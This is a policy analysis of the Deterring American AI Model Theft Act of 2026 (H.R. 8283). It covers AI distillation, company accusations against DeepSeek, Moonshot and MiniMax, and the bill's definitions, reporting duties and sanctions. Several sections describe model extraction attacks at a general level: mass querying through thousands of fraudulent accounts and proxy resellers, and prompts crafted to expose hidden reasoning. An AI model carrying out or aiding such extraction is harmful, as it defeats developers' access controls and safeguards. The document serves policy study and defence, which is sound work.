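# The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 in the House Foreign Affairs Committee

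## What is the AI model theft bill, and why was it written?

On April 15, 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026. His one cosponsor was John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China. The bill targets Chinese and Russian entities that copy American AI models. In the copying at issue, a company opens accounts with an American AI service, sends it a great many questions, and trains its own model on the answers, all without a break-in. On April 16, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported from a draft, in *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, that the Foreign Affairs Committee would take up the bill the following week.

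As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would give the State Department and other agencies 180 days to determine which foreign firms and people do this. The State Department would then publish a list of offenders, and a committee of agencies would vote on adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports of US goods and technology need a license. The President could also sanction them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions, including orders that freeze a party's property and bar Americans from dealing with it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22. The vote was 43 to 0, according to *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) by the bill tracker The Lobby. In June Huizenga offered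 the bill again as an addition to the annual defense bill, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

Huizenga's stated reason was national security. In the statement that Eastland quoted, he called such copying "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion" and pointed to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, as the sort of advance China must not get. Eastland reported that the American developers also feared that imitations, which cost almost nothing to use and lack the originals' safety features, would reduce the revenue that pays for data centers and staff.

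### How distillation works

The technical name for the practice is distillation. It means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher.

For example, a developer that wants its model to write better code might assemble tens of thousands of programming tasks and send them to the teacher through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software query a model automatically. It stores each answer with its task. Then it fine-tunes the student on these pairs, which means adjusting the student's internal numbers little by little until its answers come close to the stored ones. If the tasks are varied enough, the student also improves on tasks that were not in the set. How much the student improves depends partly on how many outputs the developer can collect and how much computing power it has for training, according to the Frontier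 Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), a paper from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Finished answers are the simplest thing to collect, but many recent models also work through a problem in written steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Those steps are valuable training material because the student can learn from them how to reach an answer. Companies usually hide or summarize them, so distillers try to reveal them with specially written prompts. A developer can also have the teacher score the student's attempts at a task, then train the student to earn high scores. The Frontier Model Forum cautioned that each of these methods also has harmless uses, which makes hostile distillation hard to detect.

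Distillation is also a common research method. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traced it to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She noted that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and that academics often distill from commercial models without objection so long as they do not build a competitor. The think tank CNAS (2026) gave the example of the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that used distillation to develop its Olmo 3 model. The practice becomes a grievance when it is done without permission. The leading developers' terms of service forbid customers to train rival models on their models' outputs, so a firm that does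 this has at least broken a contract.

Permission matters most for closed-source models, the only kind the bill would protect. Their owners keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private and let outsiders use the models only through the owners' interfaces and under the owners' terms. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini work this way. By contrast, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. The best-known Chinese example is R1, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face by that September. Anyone who wants to distill from an open-weight model can run their own copy, often under a license that allows it, and doesn't need false accounts.

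Stealing a closed model's weights differs from distillation and gives the thief more. The thief has to get into the owner's systems and copy a file that Toner put at several terabytes for today's leading models. That file gives the thief the whole model without the research team, months of work, or tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop it. A distiller gets training data and still has to build and train a model, though it may be able to shorten or skip some stages. Toner testified plainly that distillation is not enough to steal a model, but the introduced bill's opening statement of purpose conflates the two by listing model weights among the things foreign firms acquire through extraction attacks.

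### What the companies disclosed

The accusations began with DeepSeek's R1, which matched some of the best American models at a fraction of the reported cost. Shortly after its release, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT, as the Washington research institute FDD recounted in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). A year later, within two weeks in February 2026, three American developers published more detailed accounts or sent them to Congress.

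In a February 12 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reaching its models through "obfuscated third-party routers", intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. It also said the employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report ran in The News.

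Google published its account the same day and named no company. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that ability in languages other than English. Google said its systems had recognized the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributed the extraction attempts it had seen to private companies and researchers "all over the world", and it reported no direct attacks on its frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. Google's account therefore put much less emphasis on China than the accounts that reached Congress from the other two companies.

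Anthropic published the fullest account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on February 23. The company accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the three firms got access through commercial proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

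| Firm accused by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought | What linked the traffic to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | step-by-step reasoning; grading of answers; inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
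| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use | metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the firm's public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of these exchanges and DeepSeek, the firm Washington talks about most, for about one percent. These figures do not show that DeepSeek is the main offender against Anthropic. Volume is only a rough guide to benefit, though, since a small set of good reasoning examples may teach a student model more than a large set of routine ones.

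Anthropic said it had identified each firm "with high confidence". Besides the metadata, it relied on internet addresses and, in some cases, on other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. It inferred the purpose of the traffic from its pattern. A request for careful data analysis is unremarkable from one customer, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The MiniMax case looks the strongest because Anthropic caught it in progress. Within 24 hours of the release of a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. Anthropic described these signals but did not publish the records behind them. Even Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written by an advocate of sanctions, conceded that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the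 companies whose models were targeted.

### What the accused replied, and how much distillation helps

DeepSeek's most specific answer predates the 2026 accusations. It came during peer review of a paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, which contain AI-written text. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but thought that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed DeepSeek's method could work without OpenAI's examples. The denial covers only the use of OpenAI's reasoning examples to train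 R1, not what OpenAI and Anthropic later said about DeepSeek's conduct after R1.

*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Nick Lichtenberg, 2026), Fortune's article on Anthropic's disclosure, included no response from the three firms. Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against them. Much of the reaction Lichtenberg found was skeptical, and commentators pointed out that Anthropic had itself been accused over how it collects data, including in a case about scraping Reddit. Lichtenberg also noted that in September 2025 Anthropic had settled, for $1.5 billion, a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. In July 2026, after American officials had threatened sanctions, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that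 many American companies had distilled from Chinese models. The ministry did not address the account data that Anthropic had described.

It seems well supported that somebody was querying Claude on a large scale through false accounts. It is far less clear how much the Chinese firms gained, and the case for a new law depends partly on the answer. Anthropic wrote that the firms' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that the advances therefore don't prove that American export controls on chips have failed. Anthropic has long supported such controls, so it has a stake in that reading. Toner accepted that the distillation was happening, but told the Senate that public information did not show how large its role was. She thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers keep close behind, and warned against policy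 that assumes their progress depends on theft alone.

### The Select Committee's report

On the day of Eastland's story, the House Select Committee on China published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), a report on how China obtains advanced AI technology. The committee can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot send bills to the House floor. Most of the report is about chips and the machines that make them, but one of its eight findings is that China extracts capabilities from American AI developers "through industrial-scale fraud".

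The House Select Committee on China repeated the companies' figures for the scale of the copying and added its own description of the resale market. It identified two free software packages, One API and New API, that reroute requests to AI models, and counted roughly 11,000 copies of them on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also named three Chinese resellers. One, CloseAI, advertises "model distillation training" as a use for its service and counts Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two leading universities among its customers. Another, Chatfire, supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of model usage a day. On the shopping site Taobao, the committee found vendors selling access to Claude at a fraction of Anthropic's price, with 50,000 transactions on top listings.

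This is good evidence that people often get around Anthropic's and OpenAI's location restrictions. It is weaker evidence of distillation, because someone who buys a cheap Claude account on Taobao most likely wants to use Claude. CloseAI's advertisement comes closest to linking this evasion to distillation.

The Select Committee asked Congress to treat distillation of this kind as industrial espionage. It wanted the State Department to refer suitable cases for prosecution, and the Commerce Department to consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List. It admitted that some of the conduct it called stealing "exploits newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly". It recommended that Congress pass six other bills and did not include Huizenga's, though it proposed a similar definition of distillation to his.

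### How a bill moves through Congress

After a member introduces a bill, the House refers it to the committee responsible for the subject. The committee may hold a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full House. If they vote yes, the bill is "ordered reported". H.R. 8283 had reached this stage when the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated its cost in May. The House majority's leaders decide whether and when to hold a floor vote, and they can let a bill wait indefinitely. If the House passes the bill, the Senate must pass the same text and the President must sign it. Members also often try to attach their bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year. In the House, they submit the text to the Rules Committee, which chooses the amendments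 that reach the floor. Negotiators from the two chambers can still drop an adopted amendment when they settle the final version. A bill that doesn't become law during the two-year Congress in which it was introduced has to start again. For H.R. 8283, which Huizenga introduced, that Congress ends in the first days of January 2027.

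## What conduct does the bill cover, and who could be named?

Section 3 of the text that Huizenga introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives contains the bill's definitions, and they determine who could end up on the public list or under sanctions. The central term is "model extraction attack". It means "the unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another AI model. The querying must also meet at least one of three tests, which concern access, credentials and terms of service:

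- Access: it gets around the owner's access controls, whether technical, contractual or of some other kind, or its identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- Credentials: it relies on credentials that are fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized.
- Terms: it breaks terms of use that "specifically prohibit" using the model's outputs or interactions to build or improve another AI model.

The bill's definition of an attack has no minimum scale, so a few hundred queries from one account could qualify. By contrast, a White House memo on distillation that appeared the day after the committee's vote concerned "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", Just Security reported. The bill's terms test also doesn't require the attacker to know about the prohibition.

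The model must belong to a "United States person", a term the bill does not define. Claude and GPT qualify, but the closed models of the French developer Mistral do not.

### How the government could infer the purpose

A company that suspects distillation can see a customer's questions but usually not what the customer does with the answers. The bill therefore lets the government infer the purpose of the queries from the "totality of circumstances" and lists four kinds of evidence, each of which can have an innocent explanation.

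| Evidence the bill lists | Harmless activity that could produce it |
|---|---|
| Volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the queries | An automated benchmark that sends thousands of similar questions in one night |
| Concentration on specific capabilities | A programming tool whose users ask only about code |
| Coordinated use of several accounts | A company that gives each of its teams an account |
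| A match between the querying and another model's development timeline | A developer that compares its new model with its rivals' before release |

The list is close to the signals that Anthropic described in February. Several of these together are fairly good evidence of improper purpose, since people running honest benchmarks rarely use hundreds of accounts under false names. But the list is open-ended, and the definition sets no standard of proof. The list also helps to show only purpose, so the government would still have to work out who was behind the accounts.

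In *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado warned that laws against distillation could "inadvertently criminalize standard academic benchmarking". Huizenga's bill would not make distillation a crime, and someone who only measures a model's performance is not extracting its capabilities to train another one. The more realistic risk is that the agencies confuse benchmarking with distillation when a foreign lab both tests American models and trains its own.

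### The exclusion for authorized training

The bill excludes training that complies with the owner's terms, falls within a "permitted exception" or has the owner's express authorization. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business customers also uses the phrase "permitted exception". It lets customers use outputs to train models that sort or classify data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models, and fine-tune OpenAI's models through OpenAI's services.

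The exclusion would therefore protect much everyday work, but the owner would decide which work it protects. It also adds little to the definition, which already covers only "unauthorized" extraction.

### Who counts as an entity of concern

The government could name an attacker only if it is an "entity of concern". The term covers any foreign person or entity that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent company is there. It also covers foreign persons or entities that operate under the direction or control of such an entity, or that are carrying out or attempting a model extraction attack on a closed-source model that a US person owns.

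China (with Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia are countries of concern from the start. The State Department could add others under a US arms embargo, such as Iran or North Korea. The version Huizenga submitted to the House in June keeps these definitions but gives the power to add countries to the Commerce Department.

The bill covers any foreign attacker, not only Chinese and Russian firms. Eastland reported that the draft would direct the government to identify entities in China and Russia, but under the introduced text, a Canadian, Indian or French company that carries out an attack is an entity of concern for that reason alone. Such cases may well exist, since Google attributed the extraction attempts it had seen to companies and researchers around the world.

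Attackers of any nationality other than American could be named. A connection with China or Russia matters more in the rules on people who sell accounts.

### Account sellers and the exception for free expression

The bill has a separate category, "fraudulent account network provider," for foreign entities that "knowingly and intentionally" create, sell, broker or otherwise provide access to accounts. The accounts must let entities of concern use a closed-source model that the owner's location restrictions would otherwise block them from using.

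Nothing in this definition requires distillation. Any foreign person located in China is an entity of concern, so a vendor on Taobao who knowingly sells a Claude login to a student in Shanghai could be a provider, even if the student only wants help with an essay. (The student faces no penalty merely for being an entity of concern.)

Yet the bill could miss some important sellers, because its initial assessment covers providers only if they are entities of concern. A reseller in Singapore that has no Chinese owner or controller and never queries a model for its own purposes probably isn't one, however many accounts it supplies to Chinese labs. The later, routine assessments have no such condition for providers that facilitate attacks, a mismatch that looks like a drafting error. The government might therefore still identify the reseller then.

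The bill makes an exception for tools that serve free expression. Many people in China reach blocked websites through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else. A company that creates or transmits location information so that people in countries of concern can go online "for purposes of freedom of expression" does not become a provider "on the basis of this activity alone". The exception would not cover a VPN company's sales of ready-made Claude accounts.

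### Four test cases

#### A Chinese lab with thousands of resold accounts

The lab buys access to Claude from resellers and trains its own model on the answers, as Anthropic reported in February. This conduct meets all three tests. The lab is getting around Anthropic's restriction on use in China. It is using accounts in other people's names. And Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to train competing AI models without its approval. The lab itself may never have agreed to those terms, but the access and credentials tests don't depend on that.

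The lab is an entity of concern because it is in China, and a foreign reseller that knowingly supplied the accounts is a provider. Any argument would be about the facts, mainly whether the lab was behind the accounts.

#### A European start-up with its own paid account

A start-up in Lyon opens an account under its real name and location, pays its bills, and trains a chatbot on Claude's answers to sell as a competitor to Claude. It does not meet the credentials test and probably does not meet the access test, though the latter is arguable because the bill mentions contractual access controls. It does meet the terms test because it broke Anthropic's ban on training competing models. Since it is foreign, it is also an entity of concern. The government could put it on the same list as the Chinese lab and could sanction it.

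The start-up would risk much less under the contract alone than under the bill. Anthropic could suspend or close its account. For European customers, Irish law governs the contract and an arbitrator in Dublin decides disputes. The contract also generally limits each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months. Under the bill, American agencies could decide for themselves that the start-up had broken the contract, and blocking sanctions could cut it off from American suppliers and banks.

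The answer also depends on what the start-up builds and whose model it uses. Suppose it trains a small model to sort insurance claims for its own staff. OpenAI's business agreement expressly allows this. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no such exception, so the start-up would have to argue that a claims sorter does not compete with Claude.

Even one company's rules can differ between products. Customers of OpenAI's API routinely collect outputs with software, while OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid users from extracting outputs automatically.

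The bill would allow an American government to sanction a small French company over this but would not require it to, and such a sanction seems unlikely.

#### A break-in that copies weights

The plainest case of model theft would be Russian hackers using a stolen password to enter an American developer's servers and copy a model's weights. The bill's opening statement, a nonbinding "sense of Congress", mentions weights. Huizenga told the radio station WIRX that the bill responds to attacks that copy weights and architectures, and then called the practice "model extraction, or distillation" (*Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*).

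The operative definition does not clearly cover the break-in. It applies the three tests to "such querying", although it has not mentioned any querying before that. The natural reading is that the extraction itself must consist of queries, and the hackers sent none. The evidence the government may use to infer purpose also concerns only queries.

A government lawyer could argue that the opening statement treats weights as a capability, that a stolen password is an unauthorized credential, and that someone who copies a model has replicated it. This argument could succeed, but it relies on a nonbinding statement to broaden a definition. The break-in probably falls outside the bill, though breaking into a company's servers is already a crime.

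Congress could fix this easily. In June, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio submitted a House amendment on cooperation between AI companies that lists copying weights and systematically querying models as separate risks. Huizenga's June text still refers to "such querying".

#### An American company that does what the Chinese lab did

If a California company used thousands of false accounts to train its model on Claude's answers, its conduct would fit the bill's definition of an attack. But the company is not foreign, so it could not be an entity of concern, and the government could not list or sanction it under the bill. Anthropic would have to rely on its contract and existing law.

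American companies distill one another's models. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Elon Musk testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally do this. As Sokhansanj recounts it, Musk did not mention false accounts in his testimony.

It is less clear whether the agencies could name a Chinese lab's American subsidiary, because the bill does not define "United States person". US sanctions rules usually count any company organized under American law as one. If the agencies followed that practice, they could not name the subsidiary and would have to show that the Chinese parent had directed the attack.

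### The dispute over terms of service

Critics object most to the rule that covers the Lyon start-up. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supported the bill but argued that federal sanctions should not depend on a breach of a company's terms of service. She wrote that these terms are private contracts that differ between companies, change often, and prohibit much that poses little or no security risk. She would define the prohibited conduct as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities. Under that definition, the Chinese lab would still be an attacker, but the start-up would not.

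Sokhansanj, writing for the research institute LawAI, similarly argued that if every breach of terms counts as theft, the concept has "no limiting principle". He thought the more serious legal question was whether distillers use false identities or other means to get around access limits.

The contracts partly support this criticism. Anthropic can change its terms with thirty days' notice, and OpenAI treats continued use of its services as acceptance of an update. If either company extended its ban from competing models to all models, it would widen the conduct that the US government could punish, without Congress or any regulator having a say.

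It is also doubtful whether courts would enforce these terms. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, reported that users regularly break them and asked whether they are "truly meaningful, or merely a mirage". The bill does not require a term to be enforceable, so the government could sanction a company for breaking one that a court would not enforce.

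Supporters of the terms test can reply that it is much narrower than a rule against breaking terms of service, because only a term that specifically prohibits training on the model's outputs counts. For example, OpenAI forbids its European users to pass off AI output as human work, but breaking that rule could not make someone an attacker. On training, the contracts differ less than Maldonado's criticism suggests. According to Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, every major provider forbids customers to use outputs to build a competing model. Legal Layer also distinguished a customer who accepts that condition and then breaks it from someone who buys a product outright and takes it apart to see how it works.

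The exclusion and the opening statement support this reply. The exclusion protects a developer that has the owner's permission or stays within the terms. The opening statement calls authorized training a "legitimate research method" and "fundamentally distinct" from an attack. It isn't binding, but it would help a company with a reasonable claim to permission argue for a narrow reading. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from a think tank that wants stronger action, found four significant gaps in the bill, but the breadth of this definition was not among them.

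There is also a practical reason to keep the terms test. It would cover a case that Maldonado's definition would not. A Chinese developer could set up a subsidiary in a country where an American company sells access. If that company's rules allowed the subsidiary to have an account, the subsidiary could register under its own name and send millions of queries without any fraud.

This reply addresses most of the worry about arbitrary terms, but it gives no reason to put the Lyon start-up in the same category as the Chinese lab. Congress could separate them by applying the terms test only to entities based in, or controlled from, a country of concern. The access and credentials tests could still apply to every foreign attacker. The bill would then still cover the subsidiary, but would leave Anthropic's dispute with the start-up to the arbitrator in Dublin.

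### Researchers and open-source developers

Maldonado also asked Congress for explicit safe harbors for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing. She accepted that limiting the bill to closed-source models was appropriate, but feared that political pressure could later extend the law beyond its original targets.

Much of this work already falls outside the bill. The government could not name American researchers, because they are not foreign. The bill also does not cover anyone who distills from an open-weight model.

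The people at risk are foreign researchers who use closed American models without specific permission. For example, a university group in Zurich might train a small model on Claude's answers and publish the weights. That would break Anthropic's terms only if a free academic model counts as a "competing" one. The terms don't make this clear, so a cautious university might not do the work.

The definition affects security researchers more directly. To learn whether a company's defenses stop distillation, a researcher has to try it, perhaps through several accounts and with prompts designed to get around the safeguards. The researcher may then train a model on the results to measure how much the defenses let through. This testing fits the definition of an attack, whatever the researcher's motive. The exclusion helps only if the company has agreed to the test, and companies with weak defenses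 may have the most reason to refuse.

The same is true of safety research on distilled models. Sokhansanj wanted the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study whether distillation passes on a model's safeguards or strips them away. The center is American, so the bill would not stop it. A foreign university that ran the same experiment on Claude would first need to find out whether Anthropic's terms allowed it. An exemption for good-faith research and testing would remove most of this risk without weakening the bill much, because a lab that trained a commercial model on millions of answers from false accounts could hardly claim to qualify.

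## What would the government have to do, and what penalties could follow?

Section 4 of the bill that Huizenga introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would require agencies to investigate and publish. Section 5 would authorize two penalties without requiring either. Officials would have to vote on one by a deadline but could vote no, and the President could decide whether to use the other.

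### The first assessment

The State Department would have 180 days from the bill's enactment to determine which entities of concern have carried out model extraction attacks, and which are fraudulent account network providers. It would work with the agencies on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, an existing group that deals with disagreements over export licenses. The assessment would also have to cover:

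- the countries that attacks come from and where account providers operate, including their offices and data centers where possible
- any agencies of the Chinese, Russian or other governments of concern that have given attackers or providers material help
- the attackers' methods and, where possible, the number of attempted attacks in the previous two calendar years
- the strengths and weaknesses of different ways to detect attacks
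- the economic and national security consequences of successful attacks in the same two years
- what the US government is doing to help the companies affected, and a diplomatic strategy for working with allies.

Attempted attacks would be hard to count. The definition has no minimum scale, so the agencies would first have to decide whether the 24,000 false accounts Anthropic reported amount to three attacks or thousands. Their count would also mostly cover attempts that companies had noticed and chosen to report.

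The consequences of successful attacks matter more, because nobody has yet shown publicly how much distillation helps any particular Chinese lab. Just Security expects the assessment to produce findings on this, though the bill doesn't expressly require them. To judge the consequences properly, the agencies would need to know what the labs did with the answers they collected. Intelligence agencies might be able to find that out. But the agencies could also meet the requirement with a weaker assessment that repeats the companies' own figures.

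The Commerce Department, not the State Department, would consult outsiders during the assessment. It would have to approach the owners of models that attackers had targeted, along with other companies, academics and industry groups. The owners could decline to take part. Neither department would have to hear from the firms under suspicion.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the new work would require the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million through 2031, or about $7 million a year. The estimate covers online systems for collecting and sharing information about threats, as well as the required reports. With so few extra staff, the agencies would probably depend on evidence from the companies and on intelligence the government already gathers.

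### Reports, continuing work and public guidance

Within 210 days of enactment, Commerce would have to report the assessment's findings to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The report would be unclassified but could have a classified annex, and the bill does not require Commerce to publish it. Commerce would then send annual updates for three years, naming any further offenders. IAPS thought these updates might be too infrequent and end too soon, given how fast models develop, and proposed at least one a year for five years.

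Commerce would also have to assess new attacks "routinely", with no set interval or end date. It would therefore still have to look for attackers after the third update, but would no longer have to report them to Congress.

Commerce would set up a voluntary channel through which model owners could report attacks and account sellers quickly and in confidence. The Congressional Budget Office described the bill as also requiring Commerce to share information with the companies, but the text provides only for reports to Commerce. Just Security presumed that information would flow both ways in practice. IAPS noted that the bill also does not expressly let Commerce pass the reports to other agencies, although some of those agencies would vote on penalties.

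The bill does not make it easier for AI developers to warn one another. Just Security reported that uncertainty about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, has limited such warnings. It suggested that Congress could amend the bill to give these warnings legal protection.

Finally, Commerce would have to publish guidance on detecting, preventing and responding to attacks, without revealing any company's confidential information without its consent. IAPS pointed out that the assessment only has to examine detection methods, so Commerce might have to advise on prevention and response without having studied them.

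The table shows how the introduced text divides the work and when each task would be due if the President signed the bill on December 31, 2026.

| Task | Responsible | Deadline after enactment | Date in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | State | 180 days | June 29, 2027 |
| Consultation | Commerce | During the assessment | By June 29, 2027 |
| Report to Congress | Commerce | 210 days, then yearly for three years | July 29, 2027, with updates in 2028, 2029 and 2030 |
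| Routine assessments | Commerce | None | After the first assessment |
| Confidential reporting channel | Commerce | None | None |
| Attackers List | State | None | None |
| Public guidance | Commerce | 210 days | July 29, 2027 |
| Vote on the Entity List | End-User Review Committee | 210 days | July 29, 2027 |

It would be awkward for State to make the findings while Commerce consulted the companies and reported to Congress. Huizenga's *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) moved State's tasks to Commerce, and the committee adopted it at the April markup.

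### The Attackers List

The "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" would be a public web page with information about the people and entities found responsible for attacks in the assessments. The department in charge would publish it "for up to 5 years". It is unclear whether this limit applies to each entry or to the whole list. As with the guidance, officials could not reveal a company's confidential information without its express permission.

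Being on this list would directly affect an entity's reputation, but would not freeze its money or block any exports. Banks, customers and investors might well treat it as a warning that sanctions could follow. FDD Action, an advocacy organization that endorsed the bill in June 2026, cited naming and shaming perpetrators as one of the bill's main benefits.

### The Entity List

The Entity List is older and has legal force. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses it for entities that it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" have acted, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. The End-User Review Committee decides which entities are on the list. Its members are officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury.

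Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any agency on the committee can propose a name, and the committee must normally vote within 30 days after its chair circulates the proposal. A majority can add a name, but only a unanimous vote can remove one. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to two higher committees and then to the President.

The bill would keep the majority vote and require the committee to decide within 210 days of enactment whether to list certain attackers and the account providers that helped them.

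Once a company is on the list, exporters need a license to send it the items specified in its entry, which can include goods, software and technology. The requirement also applies to re-exports from other countries and transfers within a country. Almost no license exceptions are available, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and each entry states the policy for reviewing applications. For a Chinese lab, the main loss would probably be access to any American chips and servers it can still buy under existing controls. A listing would not freeze the lab's bank accounts or stop Americans from buying its services.

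The committee would also have to consider the company's affiliates, which the bill identifies by direct or indirect ownership of 50 percent or more. For example, if a lab owned 30 percent of a cloud company directly and another 25 percent through a wholly owned subsidiary, its combined stake would be 55 percent, and the committee would have to decide whether to list the cloud company too. If the cloud company were not listed, the lab might be able to get restricted chips through it.

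Commerce has suspended a stricter rule of its own, the Affiliates Rule, which would automatically apply Entity List restrictions to any firm that listed entities own by half or more (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The suspension began in November 2025 and was to last a year, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolonged it to January 10, 2027. If the rule returns before the committee votes, listing the lab would restrict the cloud company without a separate vote, and the bill's affiliate provision would add little.

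### Blocking sanctions

The second penalty is more severe. Under IEEPA, the President could block all property of an identified entity of concern that is in the United States or in the possession or control of a US person. The entity would still own the property but could not use it. For example, a New York bank would have to freeze a blocked lab's deposits. Without government permission, an American cloud company could not rent computers to the lab, even if the rental needed no export license.

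The President "may" impose these sanctions but would never have to, however strong the assessment's findings were. The bill also makes three exceptions:

- Humanitarian trade and aid: sales of food, medicine, medical devices and farm commodities, humanitarian assistance, and the payments and transport that such assistance needs.
- Government operations: authorized US intelligence, law enforcement and national security activities.
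- International obligations: the admission of foreigners whom the United States must let in, for example under its agreement with the United Nations.

The last exception has no obvious use, because the bill's sanctions restrict property, not entry into the country. The drafters may have copied it from a law that also restricts visas.

The bill's fines and prison terms apply to people who violate the sanctions, for instance by paying a blocked lab, and not to distillation itself. The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC, the Treasury office that administers most US sanctions, set the dollar figure in January 2025 (OFAC, 2025).

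Agencies normally raise such figures every year for inflation, but they did not for 2026 because a government shutdown had left them without price data for October 2025, according to a memo from the White House budget director (Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). A bank that processed a $5 million payment for a blocked lab could owe up to $10 million, while the maximum for a $50,000 payment would be $377,700. Willful violations carry a maximum criminal penalty of a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison, according to the copy of the Treasury regulations on the trade website CustomsMobile.

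### The 30-day window in the Entity List clause

As worded, the bill would leave many of its most likely targets out of the mandatory Entity List vote. The vote covers attacks, or help with attacks, "after the date of the completion of the assessment". The clause also cites only the subsection on routine assessments, not the one on the first assessment.

In the example above, State finishes the first assessment on June 29, 2027, and the committee must vote by July 29. On a literal reading, its duty to vote would cover only entities that Commerce identified during those 30 days. The attacks would also have to fall within the 30 days, because the routine assessments cover only attacks after the first assessment. The committee would therefore not have to vote on a lab for the attacks that State investigated during its six-month first assessment.

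This window would last 120 days if State finished in 90 days, but there would be no window if State finished a month after its deadline. The clause sets only one deadline, so it is doubtful whether the committee would have to vote on attackers that Commerce identified in 2028 or later.

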